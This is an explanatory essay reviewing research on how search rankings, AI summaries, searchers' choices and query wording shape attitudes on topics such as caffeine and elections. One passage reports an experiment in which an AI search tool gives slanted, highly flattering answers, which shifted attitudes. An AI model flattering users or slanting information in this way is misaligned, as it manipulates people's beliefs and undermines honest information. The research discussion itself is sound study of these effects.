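However, their main test compared how far people moved and ignored the direction. This is a weakness because a page that pulls everyone towards one side may not increase the average distance, since it also holds back people who would have moved the other way. In an unplanned analysis of direction, Draws and colleagues found that the most slanted order seemed to matter. Attitudes rose by 0.50 of a point when the supporting articles came first and fell by 0.17 when the opposing ones did.

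The likely reason is position bias. About 55% of participants clicked on the first result, but only about 15% clicked on the sixth. Supporting articles made up 74% of the pages people opened when those articles were on top, but only 32% when the opposing articles were on top. Among the 77 people who opened the same number of pages from each side, order made no difference. Order therefore seems to influence what people read, but not how much weight they give to it.

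Across all participants, the proportion of opened pages that were supportive correlated with attitude change (r = 0.34). Draws and colleagues call this an exposure effect, although it concerns the pages people opened, not all the results they were shown. The correlation does not prove that reading caused the change, since someone already warming to zoos may open more articles in favour of them. But prior opinion did not predict which side people read. Their reading in this experiment depended on the results page and apparently not on their preferences, though nobody in the sample had a strong preference.

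A person who reads mostly one side will meet its claims repeatedly, and repeated statements seem truer. The result of Draws and colleagues fits this account but supports it only weakly, because participants opened just 2.3 pages on average, and a second article on the same side usually brings new arguments as well as familiar claims. To separate the effect of repetition from that of new arguments, an experiment would have to compare several articles that repeat one argument with several that each add a new one.

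*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* describes earlier experiments, published as *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, in which undecided voters encountered similarly biased content several times on simulated versions of Google, X or the voice assistant Alexa. Each further exposure added to the shift in votes. In Wang and Liu's study, later queries added almost nothing, perhaps because the participants, unlike these undecided voters, already had opinions.

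### When the page gives an answer

An AI summary now often appears at the top of the page, where people are used to finding the right answer. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier study, with 1,736 people, of a simpler version: an answer box or voice assistant that directly answered a question about the Australian candidates.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock results pages on four debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary. The others had one at the top or in the middle that stressed either benefits or harms. The table gives the effects as d, where negative values mean movement towards the harm-framed viewpoint.

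| Outcome | Benefit summary, compared with none | Harm summary, compared with none | Benefit summary at top, compared with middle | Harm summary at top, compared with middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | 0.25 | −0.27 | 0.10 | −0.17 |
| Intended behaviour | 0.09 | −0.21 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Support for policies | 0.04 | −0.23 | −0.02 | −0.07 |

Both kinds of summary changed attitudes, but only the harm-framed ones had a statistically significant effect on what people intended to do and which policies they supported. Placement affected only attitudes. When Xu and colleagues tested the two framings separately, only the harm-framed summary changed attitudes significantly more when it was at the top of the page. The differences between the framings were not themselves significant, so these results don't establish that warnings persuade better than praise.

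People who saw opposite summaries ended up about half a standard deviation apart. Epstein and Li's numbers imply only somewhat larger gaps, of 0.6 and 0.8 standard deviations, between people who saw opposite rankings, even though those participants had no strong opinions and could read for up to 15 minutes. The topics and samples differ too much for a proper comparison, but a short summary seems able to produce much of the effect of a slanted list.

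An AI search tool can also flatter its user. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants received information for or against ranked-choice voting, where voters list candidates in order of preference. The tone was either neutral or highly flattering. The slant of the information had a strong effect on attitudes, and flattery had a smaller effect of its own. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less affected by both. All four groups received slanted information, so the experiment shows how much attitudes differed between the two slants, but not how far either slant moved people compared with a balanced answer.

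The evidence on how trust in AI affects persuasion is inconsistent. Xu and colleagues found that some summaries persuaded people more if they trusted AI in general. In the ranked-choice experiment, prior trust in AI made people less susceptible to slanted content, while a general belief in the objectivity of machines made them more susceptible. The two teams may have measured different things as trust.

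In the experiment with AI-generated podcasts mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues found that people changed their attitudes slightly more when the podcast came before the results page. This may have little to do with sound, because the podcasts were probably more one-sided than the pages. The slanted pages contained five results for each side and differed only in their order, while the researchers told the AI to focus the slanted podcasts on sources from one side. The topic also seems to have mattered, since attitudes changed more on questions such as whether obesity is a disease than on abortion, gun control or immigration.

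### Fewer opened pages

These experiments measured how a summary affects opinion, but in ordinary use a summary also changes how much else people read. The best evidence is Agarwal and Sen's field experiment, in which Google's AI Overviews cut clicks on unpaid outside links by 39.8%. The more detailed figures below come from their April 2026 draft, which reported a 38% drop.

Agarwal and Sen found that about 42% of all searches triggered an overview. In those searches, users who saw the overview clicked on 0.38 outside links per search, compared with 0.61 for users whose browser extension had removed it. Users opened no outside link in 72% of the searches that showed the overview and 54% of those where the extension removed it.

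The whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. When an overview was lower on the page, removing it made no difference (0.68 clicks with it and 0.69 without). This looks like position bias again, but Google chooses where to put each overview, and it may put them lower for questions people would want to read about anyway.

Agarwal and Sen did not measure beliefs or viewpoints, and many of the searches were presumably for plain facts, so the effect of the lost clicks on viewpoint diversity can only be inferred. Even without overviews, people opened an average of less than one page per search, too few to compare two sides. A summary that sets out both sides fairly could give them more variety than the single link they would otherwise have opened. But if the summary favours one side, the user opens no page that might contradict it in nearly three-quarters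 of searches. The wording of the summary would then matter more and the order of the links less, because a slanted ranking seems to influence people through the pages they open.

Overviews may also reduce the variety of viewpoints among users. Ten people who each open a different article on coffee may form different impressions, but if they all read similar summaries, their impressions may converge. People in the field experiment would have had little reason to notice this, since those with and without overviews were equally satisfied with their searches.

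### Do the experiments exaggerate?

One could object that experimenters create the conditions in which a results page influences opinion most. They use mock pages, choose the topic, and often recruit people with weak opinions.

A mock page that ranks every article for Gillard above every article for Abbott is more lopsided than most real ones are likely to be, although Draws and colleagues cite several studies that found viewpoint slants in real rankings. Participants also read more than usual. Those in the online US experiment spent about five minutes with the search engine, while Google users often open no results. But people treated the mock engine much like a real one. The pattern of clicks in San Diego correlated at 0.90 with the pattern in the 300 million real clicks.

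Assigned topics could bias the results in either direction. Someone who does not care about Australian politics has little reason to resist what they read, but also little reason to read it closely or remember it. A coffee drinker with heart trouble would probably read more, compare more sources and already know some of the arguments.

The objection about weak opinions has the most evidence. In the online US experiment, VMP was 38.7% among people who hardly knew the candidates and 19.3% among those who said they knew them well. It was only 10.6% in India, where voters knew the candidates and the experiment took place during a real campaign. Prior knowledge also reduced the effect of slanted information about ranked-choice voting. Among Wang and Liu's opinionated participants, slanted pages did not significantly change the overall shift.

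The larger figures therefore don't reliably predict the effect on someone with a settled view. But outside the laboratory, too, people often search because they don't yet know what to think, and a first search about a new medicine or an unfamiliar ballot measure is fairly close to these experiments. As Zweig acknowledges, even an effect of 2% to 4% could decide a close election if a search engine favoured one candidate.

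Position bias affects even people with strong opinions. When Cau and Tintarev biased the ranking against participants' attitudes, participants read more opposing articles than with a balanced ranking, but they also interacted less with the page.

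## The searcher's choice: picking results that agree

Searchers choose which results to open. If two people see the same ten links, and a coffee lover opens the friendly articles while a sceptic opens the alarming ones, the page cannot be the cause of the difference. This is the main argument that searchers produce much of their own one-sidedness. Psychologists were collecting evidence on this kind of choice decades before anyone used a search engine.

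### Festinger's theory and the doubts of 1965

In 1957, the psychologist Leon Festinger published his theory of cognitive dissonance. Dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their thoughts conflict, as when a smoker reads that smoking causes cancer. Festinger argued that once people commit to an attitude or a decision, they try to relieve or avoid this discomfort, for example by looking for information that supports the commitment and neglecting information that doesn't.

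*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) describes the usual experiment. Participants make a decision, such as whether a defendant in a mock trial is guilty, or report an attitude or habit they already have. They then choose what to read from a list of titles or summaries, typically half on each side. In an early test from 1961, mothers said whether heredity or environment mattered more for a child's development, and most then chose to hear a speech that agreed with them.

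But Jonathan Freedman and David Sears reviewed the research in 1965 and found little support for Festinger's theory. They accepted that people mostly encounter information they agree with in everyday life, but they attributed this to people's surroundings and called it de facto selective exposure. Someone who grows up among coffee farmers will hear good things about coffee without avoiding criticism of it. When experimenters gave people a free choice of information, the results contradicted the theory as often as they supported it.

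People may read mostly one side's material because more of it is available, and this can be mistaken for a preference. *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure to one another's opinions* (Frimer, Skitka and Motyl, 2017) discusses an example from the 1940 US presidential election. Republicans read mostly pro-Republican material during the campaign, while Democrats read about as much from one side as from the other. But the Republican Party had spent more than twice as much as the Democratic Party, so there was more pro-Republican material to read. After allowing for this, Sears and Freedman concluded that the Democrats had been more selective.

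Two reviews in the mid-1980s, each with at least twice as many research reports to draw on as Freedman and Sears had, found more support for Festinger. They concluded that people do favour information that agrees with their attitude under some conditions, for example when they are strongly committed to that attitude.

### An average preference of about two to one

Hart and colleagues conducted the first meta-analysis of these experiments, pooling 91 studies with 300 separate groups and just under 8,000 participants. On average, people preferred information that agreed with their views (effect size d = 0.36, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.39).

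They convert this into odds of 1.92. If someone must pick either an agreeing article or an opposing one, that means a 66% chance of picking the agreeing one. In many of the studies, however, people could take as many articles as they liked. In that case, 1.92 is the odds of opening an agreeing article divided by the odds of opening an opposing one, so a person with a 50% chance of opening an opposing article would have a 66% chance of opening an agreeing one. That preference is clear, but smaller than Hart and colleagues' phrase "almost two times more likely" suggests.

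Hart and colleagues found no sign that weak results had gone unpublished. Theses and dissertations reported a larger preference for agreeing information than journal articles (d = 1.00 against 0.35), though only seven groups came from theses. Results varied widely among the 300 groups, and in some, people strongly preferred the opposing side. By the standard calculation from the figures Hart and colleagues report, chance accounts for only about a fifth of this variation.

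The experiments are old, with a median publication year of 1981, and 84% of the groups were university students. The most common list had two agreeing and two opposing items. The average could underestimate the preference on a search page with ten links, because the preference was stronger with longer lists and among people who weren't students. It could also overestimate it, because a search engine's ranking also affects which results people choose, and the short lists of titles had nothing comparable.

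### Feeling right and being right

Hart and colleagues explain the variation by two motives. Defence motivation, the desire to protect one's existing attitudes, beliefs and habits, should lead people to favour agreeing information. Accuracy motivation, the desire to form a correct view, should lead them to choose whatever information is most useful. The table shows how the preference varied with conditions that should strengthen or weaken one of these motives. Positive values mean a preference for agreeing information.

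| Condition | d | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Issue tied to the person's values | 0.51 | 120 |
| Issue not tied to values | 0.24 | 180 |
| High confidence in one's view | 0.23 | 36 |
| Low confidence in one's view | 0.45 | 40 |
| Closed-minded people | 0.69 | 6 |
| Open-minded people | 0.11 | 6 |
| Articles from experts | 0.41 | 173 |
| Articles from novices or peers | 0.00 | 23 |
| Outcome affects the person | 0.39 | 102 |
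| Outcome does not affect the person | 0.35 | 198 |
| Agreeing information more useful | 0.54 | 17 |
| Both sides equally useful | 0.38 | 272 |
| Opposing information more useful | −0.39 | 11 |

Most of this fits the defence motive. People whose values are at stake have more to protect, and people who doubt their own view have more to fear from a good argument against it. The result for article quality also fits, because weak articles offer little threat or comfort, so readers have little reason to prefer the ones that agree with them. If accuracy had been their main concern, readers should have been drawn to good opposing articles, but they weren't.

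The last row is the best evidence for the accuracy motive. When opposing information was more useful for a task, people preferred it about as strongly as they usually prefer information that agrees with them. In one experiment, people who expected to debate an issue chose more opposing articles because they needed to know what the other side would argue. The reversal is based on only 11 groups, but it suggests that changing people's purpose can overcome their usual preference.

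The preference for agreement was no weaker among people whose own health or money was at stake, though they might be expected to search more fairly. The coffee drinker with heart trouble may read more than other people without choosing a more balanced set of results.

Hart and colleagues conclude that defence is the stronger motive. In their analysis, the conditions linked to defence explained 13% of the variation, and those linked to accuracy explained a further 7%. But they had seven measures of defence and only two of accuracy. In 272 of the 300 groups, neither side was more useful than the other, so there was little opportunity to observe the accuracy motive. Outside the laboratory, by contrast, people often look something up because they need to use the answer.

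### Seeking agreement and avoiding challenge

Someone who picks an agreeing article over an opposing one may be drawn to the first or put off by the second. The standard experiment cannot separate these motives, because choosing more articles of one kind usually means choosing fewer of the other. The difference matters on a search page, because a coffee drinker who merely enjoys good news about coffee may well read bad news that appears beside it, while one who dislikes bad news will skip it wherever it appears.

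*Echo chambers online* (Garrett, 2009) treated support and challenge as separate features of a news story, since many stories contain both. Its 727 participants were readers of two partisan US news sites, one on the left and one on the right. In early 2005, they each chose the issue that interested them most from gay marriage, social security reform and civil liberties. They then saw headlines and short excerpts for five stories from Google News and ticked any they wanted to read. Next, they rated how much they expected each story to support their opinion and how much they expected it to challenge that opinion.

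Each extra point of expected support, on a scale from 2 to 10, raised the odds that a person would tick a story by about 28%. Each extra point of expected challenge lowered the odds by only about 6%, a result just short of statistical significance. The participants showed little aversion to the other side, even though three-fifths of them called themselves strong partisans and all of them had come from a partisan site.

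One weakness is that participants rated the stories after choosing them. People may view a story more favorably once they have chosen it, and so report more expected support than they felt before choosing. This could inflate the link between support and choice.

Frimer and colleagues come closer to measuring aversion by testing whether people would accept a smaller prize to avoid opposing views. They told 202 Americans that they were in a draw for $10 and would have to read eight statements against their own position on same-sex marriage. Participants could instead read eight statements supporting their position, but then the prize would be only $7. In this study, 63% chose the smaller prize, as did 62% in a repeat with 245 people. Supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage made this choice about equally often.

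People who took the $7 draw avoided opposing statements and got agreeing ones at the same time, so they may have been paying for either. The experiment had no neutral option, such as eight statements about gardening, to separate the two motives, yet its result has often been cited as proof that people will pay to avoid the other side. The price was also low. Frimer and colleagues didn't tell participants the odds of winning, but if there was one prize for all 202, the extra $3 was worth about a cent and a half to each of them. Comparing 63% with a coin toss understates the finding, though, because a person who didn't care what they read should always have taken the larger prize.

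Another study by Frimer and colleagues uses a better baseline, undecided voters. Before Canada's 2015 election, 146 people rated from −100 to 100 how interested they were in hearing voters explain their choice. The study compared undecided voters with supporters of the two most opposed parties, the left-wing New Democrats and the Conservatives. New Democrats were more interested than undecided voters in hearing from their own side (d = 0.74) and less interested in hearing from Conservatives (d = −0.65). Conservatives were also more interested in their own side (d = 0.71), but not significantly less interested in the New Democrats (d = −0.22).

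Both groups sought agreement, but only one clearly avoided challenge. The sample of 28 Conservatives was too small to rule out a moderate aversion among them. Undecided voters may also care less about politics in general. If so, comparing partisans with them overstates partisans' interest in both sides and hides some of their avoidance. American partisans rated hearing from the other side about as appealing as taking out the trash and much more appealing than having a tooth pulled.

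Together, the two sets of results suggest that people seek agreement more consistently than they avoid disagreement. They do avoid opposing views, but this seems to depend more on who is choosing and what they would have to read. Garrett's participants could choose a news story that contained some opposing material, whereas Frimer and colleagues offered a set of statements entirely from the other side. Many web pages about coffee are more like the news story.

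### Before and after a decision

Festinger's theory applies to people who have already committed to a choice. In *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi (2013) tested whether people also search one-sidedly while they are still deciding. In their first experiment, participants considered whether to buy a digital camera and whether to stay at a resort hotel. They moved an unmarked slider to show which way they were leaning, then selected user reviews to read.

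In three experiments, people who had not yet decided did not favour reviews that supported their leaning. They said they aimed for a balance of positive and negative reviews. The third experiment also tested people after they had decided, when they did show the usual preference for supporting information.

Other researchers have found a preference for agreeing information before the final decision. Chaxel and colleagues point out that some of these researchers had asked participants for a "preliminary decision", which may already feel like a commitment. Their own conclusion applies better to people comparing two cameras online than to the coffee drinker, who decided about coffee years ago and repeats that decision every morning.

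Committing to an answer seems to affect what people look at next, even when the decision is trivial. Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues (2022), in *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, showed 28 people two patches of dots for 0.7 seconds each and asked which had more. Participants rated their confidence, then had four seconds to look at the patches again, one at a time, switching as often as they liked, before giving a final answer. They spent longer on the patch they had already chosen, especially when they were confident, even though looking equally at both would have been a sensible way to compare them. The longer they spent on the chosen patch, the less likely they were to change their minds.

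People don't have political feelings about dots, so this result suggests that biased searching doesn't require a cherished belief. Kaanders and colleagues suggest that this bias may be a basic feature of how people gather information. However, their display highlighted the chosen patch throughout, which may have attracted some of the extra attention.

A second experiment, with 18 people, tested whether the extra looking caused people to stick with their answer. In half of the sessions, the researchers controlled how long each patch appeared, and in two-thirds of those trials they showed one patch three times as long as the other. In these sessions, longer viewing had no effect on whether people changed their minds. Kaanders and colleagues later corrected an error in how they had standardised the viewing times, and the main results held.

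Kaanders and colleagues conclude that biased sampling affects a decision only when people do the sampling themselves. A simpler explanation is that people look longer at an answer because they already intend to keep it. Kaanders and colleagues argue against this by saying that looking time in the second experiment was unrelated to confidence in the final answer, but the results they report for that experiment show a strong relationship between the two. People were also no more accurate when the researchers controlled the viewing, so the biased looking did not measurably reduce accuracy.

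One-sided reading may still be harmful when people don't choose it. A second article in favour of coffee usually adds new arguments, whereas looking longer at a patch of dots doesn't add any dots. In the election experiments with slanted rankings, opinions moved even though the experimenters had decided which candidate came first.

Hart and colleagues' findings on confidence also conflict with the dot experiments, where confident people sampled more one-sidedly rather than less. The studies may have involved different kinds of confidence. In the dot experiments, confidence meant believing that an answer was correct. Many of the studies that Hart and colleagues pooled raised or lowered people's general faith in their judgement, for instance with made-up feedback, and people with that faith have less to fear from an opposing article. A coffee drinker may well have both kinds of confidence,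 and it is hard to say which would have more effect.

### The searcher and the search engine

Laboratory studies don't show how much people's preferences matter on a real results page. The best field evidence comes from the browser-extension study of two US elections, *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2023). According to *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'* (Stening, 2023), the final analysis covers 102,114 search results for 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 for 418 people in 2020. These are almost certainly counts of whole results pages, because an earlier version of the paper gives nearly the same numbers for pages. That would be several hundred pages per person, from searches people made for their own reasons.

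The study found little sign of the feared filter bubble, in which a search engine learns what a person likes and hides everything else. Google showed strong Republicans and strong Democrats similar news sources. Christo Wilson, one of the researchers, told Stening that colleagues at Northeastern University had been looking for strong partisan personalisation on Google since 2013 and had never found it.

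Only the links that people followed from Google show how they choose on a results page. The study's figures for all news browsing also include sites that people reached by typing an address or clicking on a friend's post, so those figures were likely to be more partisan. The gap between the parties was larger in the links people followed than in the results they saw, by 0.044 in 2018 and 0.059 in 2020, on a scale two points wide. The 2020 figure is more trustworthy. In 2018, the researchers took the followed links from Google's activity log, which included clicks from before people had installed the extension, so some of the links came from pages that the researchers never saw.

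Robertson and colleagues also compared partisans with independents while holding query wording constant. Strong Republicans still followed links to sources further to the right than independents did, by 0.09 in 2018 and 0.06 in 2020. Strong Democrats didn't differ significantly from independents in either year, though they read more left-leaning news in their browsing as a whole.

This seems to conflict with Frimer and colleagues, who found across all their studies that liberals and conservatives were about equally keen to stay with their own side (d = 0.63 and 0.58). Google's selection of results may explain the difference. Its news results tend to come from mainstream national outlets, which Democrats share slightly more than Republicans do. A Democrat can therefore find a fairly agreeable source at the first link, while a Republican with the same preference has to skip a few. If so, the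 two groups would click on different results even though their motives were the same.

The averages also hide large differences among participants. Robertson and colleagues counted visits to news sites that other researchers or the rating company NewsGuard had classed as unreliable. In 2020, 7% of participants made 90% of the visits to such sites from Google, whereas 25% of participants accounted for 90% of the times such sites appeared on a results page. Most people occasionally saw unreliable news in their results but scrolled past it. In both years, strong Republicans visited more unreliable news than independents did in their overall browsing.

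Robertson and colleagues put more weight on users' choices than on Google's ranking, but their co-author Katherine Ognyanova is more guarded in Rutgers' *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?*, where she says, "This doesn't let platforms like Google off the hook." The study compares groups of users, so it can show whether Google treats Republicans and Democrats differently, but not how Google affects all users alike. If a ranking put the same slanted article first for everyone, exposure would not differ between the groups, but the article could still change many minds.

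The comparison also leaves out the searcher's first choice, which is how to word the query. That wording explains part of the small gap in what the two groups saw.

Google may even broaden what people read. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) compared visitors who reached news sites through Google with those who came by other routes, scoring political alignment from 0 to 10. The average variance within a site's audience was 3.59 for visits through Google and 2.92 for other visits, so Google brought each site a somewhat more politically mixed audience. Part of the reason may be that loyal readers go straight to their favourite site, while people who arrive from a search are often there for one story. Even then, searching leads people to sources they wouldn't have picked by name.

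In *Adapting the Selective Exposure Perspective to Algorithmically Governed Platforms*, participants searched for social and political information in a version of Google where the researchers manipulated the ranking and tracked each search from the first query to the last click. The ranking affected what people read, but they still steered towards information that fitted their prior beliefs.

Rough arithmetic suggests why the dispute remains unresolved. In the experiment by Draws and colleagues, reversing the most slanted ranking changed the share of opened pages that supported the claim by 42 percentage points. If people choose between the two sides at the odds that Hart and colleagues report, someone who favours a claim would pick a supporting article 66% of the time and someone who rejects it 34%, a difference of 32 points. The experiments differ too much for the ten-point gap to mean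 anything, but a strongly slanted ranking and a typical preference for agreement seem to have effects of broadly similar size.

Whether the order of results or the searcher's preference for agreement matters more probably depends on how much the searcher already cares. Draws and colleagues found that the opinions of people with mild views did not predict what they read. Robertson and colleagues saw the clearest differences among strong partisans. In the older experiments, the preference for agreement was about twice as large for issues tied to people's values as for other issues. Someone who looks up an unfamiliar ballot measure will mostly read the top results, but may look for results they agree with when the topic is abortion.

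### From a chosen link to a changed belief

Searchers with a two-to-one preference for one side will still see the other if they read enough. Suppose the coffee drinker opens three articles from a balanced page and each time has a 66% chance of picking a favourable one. The chance of reading only favourable articles is then about 28%, compared with 12.5% for someone who picks at random, and the chance of reading at least one article from each side is 68%. But many searchers open a single page or none. Anyone who opens only one page reads only that page's account, and a searcher with this preference will pick a favourable one about two times in three.

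People also do not read every article they choose. Garrett's participants opened only about three-quarters of the stories they had ticked and not read before, although they had 15 minutes and nothing else to do. They spent about 9% longer on an opened story for each extra point of challenge in it, and about 2% longer for each extra point of support. A researcher who recorded only their headline choices would have overestimated how one-sided their reading was.

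People who spend longer reading an opposing argument are not necessarily more open to it. Garrett notes that they often do so because they are looking for its flaws. We therefore can't tell from reading time whether a coffee drinker is having second thoughts or preparing a rebuttal.

Most studies in this field measure what people choose to read but not how it affects their beliefs. Hart and colleagues included only studies of what people selected, excluding studies of how they interpreted it. Robertson and colleagues recorded visits to news sites but did not measure whether opinions changed. Reading more of one side plausibly makes people believe it more, since slanted rankings have that effect, but in field data the belief may just as well have come first and led to the clicks.

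The product experiments show that people can select information evenly and still judge it with bias. While they were still undecided, Chaxel and colleagues' participants selected reviews without favouring either side, so a record of their clicks would have suggested a fair search. Yet they judged those reviews in a way that favoured the option they were already leaning towards.

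## The search query: how the wording of a question selects its answers

Someone who searches for "benefits of caffeine" will get a one-sided view even if the search engine has no slant and treats every user alike, and even if they read every link on the page with an open mind. They never see the pages that the query left out. This is the strongest reason to look for the problem in the query, before any results appear.

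Leung and Urminsky call this the narrow search effect. A person's prior belief shapes the query, the engine returns matching results, and the belief then changes less than it would have with broader results. In *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), a Chicago Booth Review podcast, Urminsky compares this effect with the filter bubble, where the platform chooses what users see, and the echo chamber, where users choose whom to listen to. In a narrow search, users choose only the words of their query, often without noticing that they are making a choice.

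### How beliefs get into queries

Caffeine was one of six topics in Leung and Urminsky's first study. A query counted as directional if the assistant rated it above or below the midpoint of a 7-point scale. The table shows the results for each topic alongside the differences in belief (d) that Leung and Urminsky later found between people assigned to opposite queries.

| Topic | Directional queries | Correlation of belief and query | Opposite Google queries (d) | Opposite ChatGPT queries (d) |
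|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine and health | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 | 0.1 (probably a misprint) |
| Future gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 | not tested |
| Bitcoin and society | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 | not tested |

The correlations are low partly because most people wrote neutral queries, which can't match anyone's belief. As a rough calculation, if beliefs follow a bell curve, and directional queries split evenly between the two sides and all lean equally far, then the caffeine figures imply that about 66% of directional queries matched the writer's belief. The same calculation gives about 86% for gas prices and bitcoin. So people who wrote directional queries seem to have mostly favored what they already believed.

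People's search queries lean toward what they already believe even when they feel unsure. Among the 713 participants who picked a food or drink they were unsure about, the correlation between belief and query was 0.34, higher than for any of the assigned topics. It was still 0.31 after excluding the 8% who said they had wanted to confirm a belief. In a later, similar experiment, 11% said this. These percentages may be too low, since people don't always know or admit why they chose their words. But deliberate confirmation would have to be far more common than people report to explain the correlation.

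A more likely cause is that people ask about whatever they already have in mind. Van Hoof, Meppelink and colleagues argue in *Searching differently?* (2022) that people draw their search terms from the way they frame an issue. Someone who thinks of immigration mainly as a matter of crime will tend to type "crime". Psychologists have found the same habit in conversation, where people ask questions to which the answer will be yes if their hunch is right (a form of positive testing).

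Leung and Urminsky also examined real Google searches about caffeine. Of the 73 queries that users typed at least 1,000 times a month, 26% were directional, close to the 25% in the experiment. This percentage counts each query once, regardless of how often people typed it, so the directional share of all caffeine searches could be higher or lower.

Another of their examples covers the weeks between the US election of November 2020 and Joe Biden's inauguration. The more Republican a state, the more its Google users searched for "Trump win" or "Trump won" relative to "Biden win" or "Biden won" (r = 0.53). This is consistent with the smaller figures in the table, because averages for whole states usually correlate more strongly than individuals' answers. The correlation doesn't show that people typed what they believed, since a worried Democrat might type "Trump won" too. In Germany, both liking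 and disliking a politician predict searching for that politician.

Ekström, Madison and colleagues (2023), in *The search query filter bubble*, report a closer match between politics and queries. They showed 54 Swedes, mostly in their early twenties, six ready-made queries on each of eight topics and asked which one they would normally use. On every topic except Islam, participants tended to pick queries from their own political side, and their political leaning explained 12% to 39% of the variation in their choices (correlations of about 0.35 to 0.62).

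The list of options probably exaggerated the match. Earlier raters had scored each query from 1 (left) to 7 (right), and the six on immigration all scored at most 2.9 (such as "immigration open society") or at least 5.6 (such as "immigration repatriation"). A person who would have typed only "immigration" had to choose a query that leaned left or right. Other researchers have found little or no link between political attitudes and query wording, and the strength of the link may depend on the topic.

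### What opposite queries do to beliefs

Leung and Urminsky tested whether the wording matters by assigning the queries. Across six experiments with a total of 1,658 people, participants googled one of two opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad", uploaded a screenshot of the results and rated their opinion. On all six topics, the two groups' beliefs differed in the direction of the phrases they had been assigned.

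The caffeine experiment also included a balanced query. On a 7-point scale, average ratings were 5.06 after searching for benefits, 4.43 after the balanced search and 3.51 after searching for risks. Compared with the balanced query, each directional query shifted beliefs by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.45 and 0.60).

The gaps between opposite queries show how much wording can matter when people use the most slanted phrases, but few people would choose those phrases themselves. Only 17% of participants wrote a directional query about nuclear energy, the topic with the largest gap.

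In another experiment, 674 people each chose a food or drink and typed their own query into what they thought was a new search engine. Whatever they typed, the engine showed Google's top ten results for either the benefits or the risks of that item. Those who saw benefits rated the item 0.68 of a point higher than those who saw risks, a d of about 0.35 after correcting the apparent mistake discussed earlier. Excluding the 11% who wanted confirmation barely changed the effect (d = 0.34, with the same correction).

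This experiment separates the effect of the query from the effect of the results page. Everyone typed their own words, so typing a slanted phrase cannot explain the difference in beliefs. The difference came from the results, as in the election experiments with slanted rankings. Under the narrow search account, the results page also moves opinion, but the user may have caused its slant. Participants found the results equally relevant and useful whichever set they saw, so someone who gets a slanted page has little reason to suspect that it is slanted.

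The wording can also influence what people do. Leung and Urminsky had 346 students in the Netherlands google either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, summarise what they found and rate caffeine. Average ratings were 4.17 after the benefits search and 2.92 after the risks search (d of about 0.9). The students then chose an energy drink to take home, and 52% of those who had searched for benefits took the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who had searched for risks.

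The assigned query changed the choice of roughly one student in six. That is a large effect for a single search, but the drink was free and the students chose it minutes after writing a summary of one side. Writing the summary may have strengthened the effect, because people often persuade themselves when they put an argument into their own words. A regular coffee drinker who skims a results page writes no summary and has a habit to overcome, so the effect may be smaller in everyday searches.

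### How much the query explains

The experiments with assigned queries leave out the first step, in which a person's belief shapes the query. Leung and Urminsky tested the whole process in their fourth study. They asked 751 people to rate caffeine's health effects and write a query. Some participants, chosen at random, then googled their own query, while the others googled "caffeine health benefits and risks". Afterwards, everyone rated caffeine's health effects again.

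The main result is a slope, which measures how much higher a person's final rating was, on average, for each extra point in their first rating. A slope of 1 would mean the search left the differences between people intact, and a slope of 0 would mean it erased them. In the paper, the slope was 0.64 for people who used their own query and 0.55 for those who used the broad one. The paper estimates that 0.045 of the effect of prior belief came from its influence on the direction of the query.

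These numbers seem inconsistent. The slopes differ by 0.09, which would not be statistically significant, but the paper reports a significant difference of 0.14 (p = 0.029). A possible explanation, consistent with the degrees of freedom, is that both slopes come from calculations that had already excluded the part running through the query. Adding that part back gives 0.64 + 0.045, or about 0.69, for people who used their own query. This is about 0.14 above the other slope, 0.55, so the finding probably stands.

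The query explains a modest part of the influence of prior belief. Its direction accounts for 0.045 of 0.69, or less than 7%, while the difference between the two groups gives a higher figure of 0.14, or about 20%. The lower figure is probably too low, because other people's ratings of a short phrase are a crude measure of its slant. The higher one may be too high, because the broad query asked for both benefits and risks and so may have found more balanced pages than even a neutral query such as "caffeine" would.

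On these slopes, two people whose first ratings of caffeine are two points apart would end up about 1.4 points apart after googling their own queries and 1.1 points apart after googling the broad one. Most of the gap remains either way. Some of it should, because people may have had good reasons for their first rating, and one page of links is limited evidence. The rest could come from selective reading, biased interpretation or reluctance to change an answer. The query therefore helps beliefs persist, but its effect was small in the only one of these five sets of studies that measured the whole chain.

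### Wording and search history

Two people with opposing views may also get different results because Google has different data about them. To separate this effect from that of wording, researchers can run searches with software agents that pose as users. They can vary the agents' search histories while keeping the query the same, or vary the query while keeping the history the same.

*It matters how you google it?* (2024) used such agents to test queries about immigration and climate change that earlier research had linked to people's politics. The sources differed substantially by query but not by search history. Ekström and colleagues describe earlier audits with a similar result. One found no measurable effect of search history, and another found that the time of the search explained most of the variation between users.

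*Algorithmic Amplification of biases on Google Search* (2024) reports partly conflicting results. It combined surveys with search tasks on abortion and found that people with opposing attitudes received different results because their vocabulary and search histories differed. The difference in method may explain the conflict, since an agent's manufactured history may not reproduce a real person's years of searching. Google also tends to move up sites that a user has visited before, so two people's results can differ even if Google makes no judgement about their politics.

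Personalised results also seem to be unstable. The University of Twente's *UT research debunks the filter bubble myth* reports that results vary a great deal between users, platforms and moments, but that the differences keep shifting. The words a person uses for an issue probably change more slowly, so over repeated searches, wording may tilt their results more consistently than personalisation does.

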